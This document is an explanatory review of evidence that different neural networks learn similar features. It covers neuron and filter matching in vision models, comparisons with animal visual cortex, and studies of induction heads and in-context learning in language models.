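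Li and colleagues paired each neuron in one network with the most correlated neuron in the same layer of another. In one pair of networks, 17% of first-layer neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth (all but about 30 of its 384 neurons), then fell to 75% in the fifth. The most correlated pairs were nearly perfect counterparts, and mostly the same pairs ranked highest by mutual information, which also detects non-linear relationships.

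A neuron in one network may have no match in another because the other network never learned its feature, or because the other network divides the same information among its neurons differently. For example, one network might represent human faces with six neurons and another with five. To test for the second possibility, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons predicted each target reasonably well, with an error of 0.24 compared with 0.17 for the whole layer. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons did almost as well as the whole layer. From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the team couldn't tell whether the networks had learned different features there or the fitting procedure had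 failed.

Some groups of similar neurons also had more members from one network than the other. For example, four neurons in one network and three in the other all responded to green objects. Matching neurons could also differ greatly in average activation, which was 122 for a second-layer horizontal-line neuron in one network but about 27 for similar neurons in two of the others.

The low match rates in the middle layers could be compatible with the Circuits team's report of curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model it examined carefully. If one network has curve detectors at 0, 36, 72 degrees and so on around the circle, and another has them at 18, 54, 90 degrees and so on, each neuron might correlate only moderately with its nearest counterparts, even though both networks have the full family. The sparse predictions could have revealed this, but they failed in those layers.

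The cutoff of 0.5 is also somewhat arbitrary, and Li and colleagues didn't report how many neurons would pass it in untrained networks. A high correlation doesn't prove that two neurons represent the same feature, as the earlier example of fur texture and dogs' bodies shows. The firmest result is the contrast between layers, since the same rule yielded far more partners in the first layer than in the fourth.

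### Filters from 647 networks

Researchers can also compare weights without running any images through the networks. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, collected 647 convolutional networks trained on 71 datasets for 11 kinds of task, and extracted all their ordinary three-by-three filters, about 1.46 billion. More than half of the networks (355) were ImageNet classifiers.

They scaled each filter by its largest weight to compare only the patterns, then applied principal component analysis. This method finds a set of basic patterns v₁ to v₉, ordered by how much of the variation they account for, and writes each filter f as

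f = m + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c₉v₉

where m is the average filter. A three-by-three filter has only nine weights, so nine patterns can reproduce any filter exactly, and a perfect fit means nothing. What can differ between groups of networks is how often each coefficient c takes each value. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore made a histogram of each coefficient for each group and measured the distance between two groups as

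D = Σ aᵢ · [KL(Pᵢ‖Qᵢ) + KL(Qᵢ‖Pᵢ)]

Here Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the two groups' histograms for pattern i, and aᵢ is the share of variation that the pattern accounts for. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical histograms and grows as they become more different.

The distances were small between most tasks, most kinds of training image and models of the same family. The clearest exception among tasks was the discriminators of generative adversarial networks, which learn to tell real images from generated ones and had filters that looked almost random. Networks trained on medical images also stood out, but the researchers attributed this to layers full of near-zero filters, which they saw as a sign that the networks were too large for their task. The difference may therefore come more from excess capacity than from medical images needing special filters.

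Gavrikov and Keuper also retrained several networks on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, changing only the random seed. The distance between runs stayed below 0.0006 for ResNet-9 but reached 0.026 for MobileNetV2, so how closely retraining reproduces the filters depends partly on the architecture.

Filters also varied with depth, and those from the last tenth of a network's layers differed most from the rest. Classifiers differed from one another most in their earliest and latest layers, contrary to the usual view that early layers are much the same everywhere. But this doesn't undermine the evidence for Gabor filters, because the database leaves out larger filters, such as the 11-pixel ones in AlexNet's first layer, and its three-pixel filters are too small to show several stripes.

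The survey is by far the largest of its kind, but it compares collections of filters, not individual filters. Two networks could use the same mix of small patterns but connect them in completely different ways. Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge that their sample is biased towards classifiers and natural photographs.

### Recurring patterns in depthwise filters

An ordinary convolutional layer has a separate filter for every pair of input and output channels. If X_j is an input channel, the output channel Y_i is

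Y_i = Σ_j K_ij ∗ X_j

where ∗ means sliding the filter K_ij over the channel. A depthwise separable layer, common in newer convolutional networks, has only one filter per input channel and then mixes the results:

Y_i = Σ_j W_ij (K_j ∗ X_j)

The mixing weights W, called pointwise weights, combine channels only within a single position. All the spatial patterns are therefore in the depthwise filters K_j, which makes these patterns easier to study.

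In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) saw no clear structure in randomly sampled filters from ordinary networks such as VGG and ResNet, but depthwise filters showed clear patterns even in the deepest layers. To count these patterns, they trained an autoencoder to compress each filter into a single number between 0 and 1 and then rebuild it. They used more than a million 5×5 filters and more than a million 7×7 filters. They then decoded evenly spaced numbers to produce a spectrum of typical patterns and named the main ones by eye.

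The most common pattern was a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bump minus a wider one:

exp(−r²/2σ₁²)/σ₁² − exp(−r²/2σ₂²)/σ₂², with σ₁ < σ₂

where r is the distance from the centre. The result is a positive spot surrounded by a negative ring, so the filter responds to a spot brighter than its surroundings. Others were the reverse of this pattern, its first and second derivatives (which respond to edges and bars), and crosses.

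The researchers counted a seven-by-seven filter as clustered if its cosine similarity to one of the decoded patterns, which is 1 for filters of identical shape, was above 0.7. By this rule, they classified about 97% of the filters in ConvNeXtV2-Tiny, 95% in ConvNeXt-Tiny, 81% in a HorNet, 79% in a MogaNet and 57% in a ConvMixer. Random filters would almost never pass, because two seven-by-seven filters with independent random weights typically have a similarity within about 0.15 of zero.

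The mix of patterns varied mainly with architecture and depth. In ConvNeXtV2, crosses became more common in later layers and made up almost all the recognized patterns in the last one. Crosses were much rarer in EfficientNet-B4. One layer of HorNet-Tiny had almost none of the usual patterns, although the neighbouring layers had them, and the researchers could not explain why. Training data also mattered, as the patterns were missing from a ConvMixer trained on only ten ImageNet classes and from one trained on CIFAR-10. Babaiee and colleagues suspect that the patterns need varied training images, but the ten-class network was also deliberately overtrained, so lack of variety may not be the only cause.

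In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues tested whether similar-looking filters are interchangeable by moving them between networks. They divided ImageNet into man-made and natural objects, trained a ConvNeXt on the man-made ones, and copied its depthwise filters into a new network. They froze these filters and trained everything else on the natural objects. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as without copying, and fell only to 86.2% when they shuffled the copied filters across layers. In 2014, Yosinski and colleagues found that copying deeper layers from a network trained on dissimilar categories reduced accuracy, but they used an ordinary convolutional network and copied all the weights in those layers.

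The filters also worked across architectures. A small ConvNeXt reached 55.5% on a collection of pet photographs using frozen filters from a HorNet trained on pictures of food. It reached 52.4% using filters that another ConvNeXt had learned from the pet photographs. Filters from large datasets generally worked better than those from small ones, whatever the images showed.

These results show that the filters are reusable, but they may also mean that the exact filters matter little once the pointwise weights can adjust to them. The paper doesn't report training the same networks around frozen random filters, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. The filters do matter to some extent, because those learned from about 2,000 flower photographs reduced accuracy on food by 8.2 points. When the researchers froze the pointwise weights instead, accuracy dropped sharply even with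 weights from the same dataset, so it's hard to tell whether pointwise weights are specialized or just difficult to train around.

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, went further and claimed that eight filters are enough. They took 50 patterns from an autoencoder and replaced each filter in a trained network with the closest match of the form af + b, where f is one of the patterns and a and b are numbers chosen for that filter. They then removed patterns one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy dropped steeply once fewer than about eight remained. After a second search among similar patterns, they settled on eight. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after replacement, with no further training.

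| Network | Filters replaced | Original | 50 patterns | 10 evenly spaced patterns | 8 selected patterns | 8 random filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 75.4% | 1.0% | 76.7% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXtV2-Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 82.8% | 0.1% |
| HorNet-Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 79.4% | 66.3% | 76.0% | 1.0% |
| HorNet-Small | 17,232 | 83.5% | 81.3% | 70.5% | 78.1% | 1.0% |

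Random filters left the networks close to chance accuracy, which is 0.1% for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The HorNet results are better evidence of recurrence than the ConvNeXtV2 results, because the researchers had selected the eight patterns on ConvNeXtV2-Tiny. However, random filters are an easy control to beat. Ten evenly spaced patterns from the autoencoder also did very badly in ConvNeXtV2, so the choice of patterns matters a lot in that family. In HorNet, those ten patterns kept most of the accuracy, so the choice of the eight seems less special there. Babaiee and colleagues also report more than 80% accuracy on ImageNet for networks trained with the eight filters frozen from the start.

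### Neurons shared by models trained for different purposes

Li and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture and task, whereas *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid and colleagues, 2023) searched eight models with a mix of architectures and tasks. Three were convolutional networks with the same architecture, one trained with category labels, one with captions, and one on images alone. Two were vision transformers trained without labels, and the other three generated images.

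Dravid and colleagues created 1,600 images with one of the generators and ran them through the other models. They resized the activation maps, which show where in an image each neuron is active, to the same dimensions and calculated correlations between neurons over all images and positions. Unlike Li and colleagues, they searched every layer. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches, then looked for generator neurons with such a match in every other model.

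Each dataset typically yielded about 50 shared concepts. For photographs of tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, these included the fish, the person's head and hands, shading and contours. The researchers also adjusted the generator's input until its neurons matched the activity of their partners in other models. This improved its reconstructions of real photographs on most measures, which shows that the matched neurons carry usable information about an image.

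The variety of models makes this better evidence of universality than a comparison of similar classifiers. But 50 concepts is few for models with thousands of neurons each. The matching rule also sets no minimum correlation, so it would return some pairs even from unrelated sets of neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) extends the search to newer transformers, pairing image generators with OpenCLIP vision transformers at four sizes. It illustrates the matches with the images that most excite both neurons, so readers still judge the matches partly by eye.

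*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), the broadest recent comparison of architectures, gives each model a universality score, averaged over 50 dimensions of its internal representation. One part of the study compares 64 ImageNet classifiers: 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers, 6 MLP-Mixer networks, and 3 hybrids. Other parts vary the training objective and the data. The training objective made a slight difference in some groups, but no single design choice accounted for universality. Among tasks, object classifiers scored highest and models trained to remove noise from images scored lowest. The scores describe the models' representations, not the circuits that compute them.

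### Why photographs produce Gabor-like filters

The first layer produces the most reliable matches, and theorists had an explanation for this before deep networks became common. In *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images* (1996), Olshausen and Field looked for a set of patterns φ that could reproduce small patches of natural photographs while using only a few patterns for each patch. If I is a patch, the method minimizes

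Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the error in reproducing the patch, summed over its pixels. The second penalizes the amounts aᵢ of each pattern, favouring a few large values over many small ones, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The patterns that emerged were localized, striped and oriented, much like Gabor filters, because most patches of the photographs are fairly uniform or contain an edge or two, so a few edge-shaped patterns can describe them well.

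A related explanation comes from independent component analysis, which Bell and Sejnowski applied to photographs in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes Are Edge Filters* (1997). This method looks for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible, so that knowing one output helps as little as possible in predicting the others. Principal component analysis requires only zero correlation, a weaker condition, and on natural photographs it produces wave-shaped filters that stretch across the whole patch. An edge activates many of these filters at once, so their outputs depend on one another even when they are uncorrelated. Localized edge filters reduce this dependence.

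Both theories predict that systems describing natural photographs efficiently will develop Gabor-like filters, whatever the description is used for. They also predict that the filters won't appear if the training images are pure noise, which has no edges. The first prediction fits the appearance of Gabor filters across datasets and training objectives. But neither theory requires two systems to learn the same individual filters, because many sets of filters that cover the possible positions and orientations would describe photographs about equally well. Some of the unmatched first-layer neurons in Li and colleagues' networks may belong to such alternative sets.

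Classifiers are trained to produce correct labels, and their training objective doesn't directly reward a sparse or independent description of the image. Such a description presumably makes classification easier, but the two theories don't prove that training will find it. The theories are harder to apply to later layers. The first layer receives pixels, whose statistics are the same for every network trained on the same photographs, but later layers receive the outputs of earlier layers, which differ between networks. The combinations worth detecting also depend increasingly on the labels. Predicting curve detectors or high-low frequency detectors in this way would require knowing what the preceding layers had learned.

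Depthwise filters recur at every depth, so they need a different explanation. Babaiee and colleagues point to scale-space theory, which derives Gaussian filters and their derivatives from general requirements, such as treating all directions alike and not creating new structure when blurring an image. These requirements concern spatial patterns, so they could apply to depthwise filters in any layer, but they don't determine how the pointwise weights combine channels. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) applies the theory to the eight master key filters. Two look like Gaussian bumps but don't fully fit the model. The weights of a true Gaussian filter add up to one, whereas the extraction procedure had forced the weights of every filter to add up to zero.

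### Cells for orientation, curvature and texture in animals

Animal brains are a different kind of sample because no engineer designed them or chose how to train them. They aren't completely independent evidence, however. Early designers of convolutional networks took ideas from the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes see, and physiologists' discoveries influenced which features researchers later looked for in networks.

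The best-established match is with cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), Hubel and Wiesel described cells that respond to a bar or edge at one orientation but only weakly to the same shape turned 90 degrees. They later found such cells in monkeys. Gabor functions describe the simplest of these cells well, though Babaiee and colleagues cite work in which derivatives of differences of Gaussians describe the cells' tuning more accurately.

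In *Independent Component Filters of Natural Images Compared with Simple Cells in Primary Visual Cortex*, van Hateren and van der Schaaf (1998) tested the theory of independent components against these cells. The filters and cells from macaque monkeys matched well in length and in how narrowly they were tuned to orientation. But nearly all the filters had very fine stripes, while the cells covered a much wider range of sizes.

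First-layer filters and V1 cells are wired differently. A first-layer filter in a classifier takes pixels as input. In the brain, signals first pass through cells in the retina and thalamus that respond to light or dark spots. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a V1 cell becomes selective for orientation by adding up signals from thalamic cells whose spots lie along a line. Reid and Alonso (1995), in *Specificity of Monosynaptic Connections from Thalamus to Visual Cortex*, found connections in cats that broadly agreed with this proposal. The wiring may be more similar one step later. Hubel and Wiesel also proposed that other V1 cells combine several simple cells with the same orientation, and so tolerate small shifts in position. Second-layer neurons in InceptionV1 do something similar when they add the outputs of paired Gabor filters.

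Curve detectors have counterparts in V4, a later area of the visual cortex. Pasupathy and Connor (1999), in *Responses to Contour Features in Macaque Area V4*, recorded from individual cells while showing monkeys angles and curves that varied in sharpness and direction. Many cells preferred curves or angles pointing in a particular direction, much as InceptionV1's curve detectors each prefer one orientation. The match is loose because some of the V4 cells preferred sharp angles, whereas the curve detector that the Circuits team studied responded less as corners became sharper. The recordings also don't show which cells provide the input to a V4 cell, so they can't show whether it builds curves from short tangent segments as InceptionV1 does.

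Researchers found high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks before they published evidence for them in mice. Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Bipartite Invariance in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex*, recorded the responses of V1 cells to natural images and trained a neural network to predict them. They used this network to create varied sets of images that should all excite a given cell, then showed the images to mice to confirm the predictions. Many cells had a field of view with two parts. A strong response required a fixed pattern in one part and a texture in the other, and the texture could shift position without weakening the response. In natural images that strongly excited the cells, the border between the two parts tended to follow the edge of an object where the spatial frequency changed.

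This response resembles that of a high-low frequency detector, and both could help to separate an object from its background. But the mouse cells require a fixed pattern on one side, while the neurons in InceptionV1 compare two frequencies without needing a particular pattern on either side. An artificial network helped to create the images, so its tendencies could have influenced their appearance, though the tests on live mice reduce that concern. To compare the wiring, researchers could test whether a mouse cell receives excitation from one group of frequency-selective cells and inhibition from another, as Schubert and colleagues found in InceptionV1. They may be able to do this with MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from mouse visual cortex with a map of the connections between cells, because Ding and colleagues observed the same two-part responses there.

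## Induction heads, found by scoring attention patterns in many language models

Comparing neurons across vision networks requires a rule for deciding that two neurons match, but researchers can often compare attention heads without one. They write a test text in which they know where a certain kind of head should attend, then measure how much of each head's attention goes there. This gives one number per head, and the same test works on any transformer whose attention patterns they can record. They have used it mainly to look for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

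### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

After the tokens "cedar lamp river cedar", an induction head raises the logit of "lamp" because "lamp" followed "cedar" earlier in the text. "Cedar lamp" needn't have appeared in the training data, since the rule of predicting B after A B … A applies to any two tokens.

One attention head can't do this alone. Its attention score depends only on the residual vectors at two positions, and in the first layer each vector represents little more than the token at its position. At the second "cedar", the head would have to attend to "lamp", but nothing about the token "lamp" shows that "cedar" came before it.

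A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies the missing information. At every position, it attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the residual stream, using different directions from those that encode the current token. The last column of the table shows which positions match when the induction head attends back from position 4.

| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Match with "cedar" |
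|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cedar | nothing useful (no earlier token) | no |
| 2 | lamp | "the token before was cedar" | yes |
| 3 | river | "the token before was lamp" | no |
| 4 | cedar | "the token before was river" | no |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 4, it forms its query from the current token, "cedar", and compares that query with keys formed from what the previous-token head added. Only position 2 matches, so most of the attention goes there. The OV circuit then reads the token at position 2 and raises the logit of "lamp".

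In symbols, write e_t for the vector of the token at position t, and P for the OV matrix of the previous-token head. After the earlier layer, the residual vector at t is roughly e_t + Pe_{t−1}. The induction head's score from the current position s to position t is then mainly

(Qe_s) · (KPe_{t−1}) / √d

which is large when the token at s is the same as the token at t − 1. What the head writes is OVe_t. Researchers call this arrangement K-composition, because the head's keys depend on the output of another head.

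A model can produce the same behaviour in at least one other way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, mentions evidence of it in GPT-2, which adds a vector for each token's position to the residual stream. At position 4, an earlier head attends to the first "cedar" and copies its position, 1, rather than its identity. The induction head shifts this by one and attends to position 2. Both versions have the same attention pattern and make the same prediction, but the induction head depends on a different kind of earlier head in each, so they differ on the axis that Trott calls relational.

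### The prefix-matching and copying scores

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on random text, because they couldn't yet work out the circuits in large models with MLP layers. Their definition has two parts, one for what the head attends to and one for its effect on the output.

The prefix-matching score measures where the head attends. Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeated the sequence four times. From the second copy onwards, every token has occurred before, and an ideal induction head attends to whatever came after the earlier occurrence. For example, position 30 holds the fifth token of the second copy, so the head should attend from there to position 6. For two copies of a sequence of n tokens, the score is

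(1/n) Σ A(n + i, i + 1), summed over i from 1 to n

where A(s, t) is the share of attention that goes from position s to position t. An ideal head scores 1. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.03 on two copies of 25 tokens.

The copying score measures how strongly a head's output favors the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues converted the head's output directly into logits, subtracted the average logit, and set negative values to zero. They then calculated how much of the remaining increase went to the attended token, compared with the other tokens in the sequence, and rescaled the result so that a head scores 1 if it raises only the attended token and −1 if it raises only other tokens.

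Using random tokens rules out the possibility that a head attends to a word simply because that word often follows the current one in English, as it might in ordinary text. In a random sequence, the head can use only the repetition to determine where to attend.

In small attention-only models, both scores correlated well with measurements taken directly from the weights. The scores vary continuously, although a distinct group of heads scores far above chance. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. These heads attend to the same tokens an induction head would, but they lower the probability of those tokens. A survey that records only attention would count them as induction heads.

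### The study of 34 models at Anthropic

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers trained by Anthropic. Many were small, with one to six layers, and some of these had no MLP layers. Six formed a series ranging from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

Induction heads appeared suddenly in all the models with at least two layers. The team reported that this happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which was 1–2% of the total for the large models. For the small models, they also gave a slightly earlier range of 1 to 3 billion tokens.

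In the same window, the models became much better at in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues used this term for any improvement in prediction that comes from having more of the text to go on. They measured it as

(loss at the 500th token) − (loss at the 50th token)

where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. A more negative score means more in-context learning. Before the window, the loss fell by less than 0.15 between those two positions. Afterwards it fell by about 0.4, which corresponds to a probability around 1.5 times as high for a typical correct token. More than three-quarters of the final improvement appeared in this window, which also shows up as a bump in the training loss.

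The models' predictions also changed in ways consistent with induction. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which recurs in the passage. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley". One-layer models, which can't combine two heads in sequence, formed no induction heads and never learned to make much use of longer context.

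The 0.4 figure was nearly the same for a two-layer model and for the one with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues treat this as some evidence that small and large models use the same mechanism. But they point out that large models start from a lower loss at the 50th token, which probably makes the same reduction harder. The loss at the 50th token also falls as a single model trains, so they caution that a constant score after the jump doesn't mean the mechanisms behind it stay the same.

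The location of induction heads varied with model size. In the small attention-only models, they formed in the last layer. In five- and six-layer models with MLPs, most formed in the second-to-last layer. In the two largest models, most were in the first half of the network. Searching only the final layers would therefore work in some of these models and fail in others.

The 34 models are also not fully independent, because those with the same training data saw it in the same order. The team repeated the small-model experiments on a dataset of books and saw the same change, but they trained each model only once, so the study can't show how much induction heads vary when only the random seed changes. The large models had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, each at about twice the training steps of the last, so two events between the same pair of checkpoints could have happened quite far apart in training.

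### Which of the evidence is causal

Induction heads and the improvement appear together, but this doesn't show that one depends on the other. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point a general ability to combine heads in different layers. Induction heads would then be one result of this ability, and other combinations could account for some of the improvement.

To test the connection, they changed the architecture so that one layer was enough for an induction head. In an ordinary head, the key k at position j comes only from the residual vector there. In the modified "smeared key" models, each head could mix in the key of the preceding position:

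new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here α is a number the head learns, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is near 0, the key at "lamp" describes "cedar", so the head no longer needs a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change formed induction heads and showed the jump in in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models never did. Two-layer models with the change showed the jump earlier than usual. This is good evidence that lack of access to the preceding token had limited the small models. Olsson and colleagues tested the change only in one- and two-layer models, and they consider it weak evidence about large ones.

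They also ablated heads one at a time in the small models, more than 50,000 times across heads and checkpoints. In the main version, they recorded the attention patterns from a normal run, then removed a head's output while holding later heads to the recorded patterns. This separates what the head contributes to the content of later computations from its influence on where later heads attend. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLP layers, but interactions between MLP layers and attention heads can make a single ablation hard to interpret.

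The team didn't run these ablations on the six full-scale models because of the cost. Their own overall grading reflects this.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

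Many later summaries dropped the distinction between the columns. The paper's widely known suggestion that induction heads drive most in-context learning in large models was a hypothesis, supported by timing, a few examples and extrapolation from small models.

### Checks in other models

Two outside researchers added short replications to the paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models and tested whether simple attention patterns could replace the heads. Making the previous-token head always attend to the token before recovered 99% of the loss that the model suffers without the head. For the induction head, a pattern of exact A B … A matches plus attention to the first token recovered only about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

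Tom Lieberum searched the public GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models for heads that met both parts of the definition. He found candidates mostly from the middle layers onwards, later than in Anthropic's largest models.

Neel Nanda, one of the paper's main contributors, extended the search to dozens of open models in his *Induction Mosaic* (2022), a collection of heat maps with one square for each head. He scored attention on repeated random tokens and found high-scoring heads across a wide range of models. This is the broadest evidence that the attention pattern recurs. But the scores measure only where a head attends (the QK half), so they can't distinguish induction heads from heads that attend to the same token and suppress it. Nanda also didn't test the effect of removing heads.

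In *Towards Universality*, Wang and colleagues (2024) found an induction circuit in Mamba that they consider structurally analogous to the one in transformers. Mamba has no attention heads, so there are no attention patterns to score. Instead, it carries a state of fixed size from token to token and updates it at each step. One difference from the transformer circuit is that Mamba writes the information about a token into its state one position late, when it processes the next token, which they call the "off-by-one" motif. The result supports universality at the level of the algorithm, though the components can't be the same.

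### Redundant heads and variation between seeds

Most models have several induction heads. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They used an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads each, small enough to retrain many times on a laptop.

The model was trained on a matching task instead of text. Each sequence contained two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the pictures again. The model had to give that picture's label. Labels changed randomly between sequences, so memorizing them didn't help. The model first learned to guess between the two labels it had just seen, which gave 50% accuracy, and then improved suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

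All eight heads in the second layer behaved somewhat like induction heads, and the strongest one could solve 98% of cases with the other seven switched off. Removing only that head also left accuracy at about 98%, because the other seven could compensate. Removing any other single head made almost no difference. Singh and colleagues therefore caution against concluding that a head does nothing from an ordinary ablation, which removes one head at a time. Leaving only one head on was much more informative, and a head's performance in that test corresponded well to its attention score.

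When Singh and colleagues trained the model with only one active head in the second layer, it still learned the task, but more slowly. Three previous-token heads fed the induction heads, and some induction heads could use more than one of them.

The first layer's role also differed from the standard account. In the two-layer models that Olsson and colleagues had analysed, this layer mainly affected where induction heads attended. Here, it also contributed to what they copied, which attention patterns alone would not show. When Singh and colleagues removed the output of the five first-layer heads that were not previous-token heads, while holding the second layer's attention patterns fixed, accuracy fell to 34%.

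To find out why induction heads appear so suddenly, the team trained the model with parts of the circuit fixed to their ideal outputs from the start, a technique they call clamping. This separated three things the model has to learn:

- attending to the previous token and copying it forward
- matching the current picture with that copied information
- copying the right label to the output

Each of the last two parts improved smoothly when the other two were clamped. Learning all three together produced a long plateau and then a jump, because none was much use until the others had begun to work. More kinds of picture slowed the matching, and more labels slowed the copying. Differences in data could therefore lead two models to form the same circuit at different times.

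Singh and colleagues repeated the experiments with five sets of random starting weights. Their main findings about the circuit's parts held in all five, and changing the order of the training data made little difference. But a new model learned more slowly when they gave it a trained first layer that had started from different weights than when they gave it one that had started from the same weights as its own. First layers with different starting weights did the same job but wrote the information in different directions, so the second layer had to learn where to read it.

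These five runs show that two models can have induction heads of similar strength but differ in how many heads matter, how those heads are connected and which coordinates they use. The model was tiny and the task artificial, so the runs can't show how often a language model would learn the same arrangement.

### Removing induction heads from three larger models

In the single-author preprint *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) combined an attention test with ablation in three models, each with about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B come from different organizations and were trained on different data. The third, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token.

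Xu built 2,000 sequences in which a random pair of tokens A B appeared once among filler and A appeared again at the end. Xu selected every head that gave B at least 50 times as much attention as a typical other position. Xu then removed all the selected heads together and measured how often the model's top prediction was B. As a control, Xu removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

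| Model | Heads selected | Normal accuracy | Without those heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

The same procedure found heads whose removal nearly eliminated correct answers in all three models, which is better evidence of a shared function than attention scores alone. But the models did very badly on this test even before the heads were removed. OLMo's correct answers fell from 20 out of 2,000 to one. The models may have done badly because only one token of the pattern recurs before the answer, whereas the standard test repeats whole sequences. Xu also tested the four OLMoE heads on ordinary web text, at places where the next word had occurred earlier. Removing them there also harmed the predictions much more than removing random heads did.

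Removing random heads as a control didn't lower accuracy in Pythia and OLMo, which makes the control convincing for those models. In OLMoE, removing random heads also eliminated most of the correct answers. Xu attributes this to other heads in the same layers that perform related functions.

Random controls can also mislead, as Xu found with a larger set of heads. In Pythia 1B, removing one random set raised accuracy from 4% to 36%. Eight other random sets gave an average accuracy of 8%, ranging from under 1% to 28%. Xu could not explain the jump and recommends at least five random sets whenever a control has a large or unexpected effect. By that standard, the single control for OLMoE in the table isn't enough.

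To test the connection with previous-token heads, Xu removed eight or nine of them from each model. Accuracy on the same task fell to zero in Pythia and OLMo and to 0.30% in OLMoE, as the two-step mechanism predicts. However, Xu lists exactly the same control results as for the induction heads, although this experiment removed at least twice as many heads, and from different layers. The previous-token result therefore seems to lack a matched control.

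The number of heads that had to be removed for nearly the full effect also varied between models. It was two in OLMo and about six in Pythia 1B, where some of the six also attended strongly to the first token of the text. The number of heads above the threshold varied even within the Pythia family. Pythia 1B had three, while a Pythia model with 410 million parameters had eleven. The smaller model has three times as many heads in total, but total head count can't fully explain the variation, because OLMo has twice as many heads as Pythia 1B and needs fewer of them.

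Xu had only one training run of each of these models, so to compare seeds, Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on children's stories and a task that required recalling a code word from earlier in the text. The method selects heads whose output becomes more varied across prompts during training, and it selected different heads in each run. In one run, it selected four heads in the first layer. Removing them reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads in that layer had no effect.

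Xu concludes that each run used its own heads, but one result contradicts this. Removing the same four first-layer heads from a second run cut its accuracy from 53% to 25%, about as much as removing the heads the method had picked for that run. Xu's random control for the second run covered only late layers, so removing any four first-layer heads might have done similar damage. In either case, the method missed first-layer heads that affected the second run's accuracy.

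### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

In-context learning has two common meanings. Olsson and colleagues meant that a model's predictions improve over the course of a text. Many other researchers mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task and the model has to complete the next one, as in "cat → cats, house → houses, tree →". Induction alone can't produce "trees" here, because the word doesn't appear earlier in the prompt.

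A different mechanism may better explain how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes attention heads that gather information about the task from the examples and write a compact representation of it, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream on another prompt can make the model do the task without any examples. On few-shot prompts in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the heads with the largest causal effect attended most to the answers in the examples. Several of these heads did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens, even though their attention to the answers looks like induction.

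*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in twelve models, including GPT-2 models and seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Ablating heads of each kind showed that few-shot performance depended mainly on function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. The two groups are distinct but correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. If a head scores highly on both measures, removing it as an induction head also removes part of the function-vector mechanism, and an experimenter could easily attribute the resulting drop in performance to the loss of induction.

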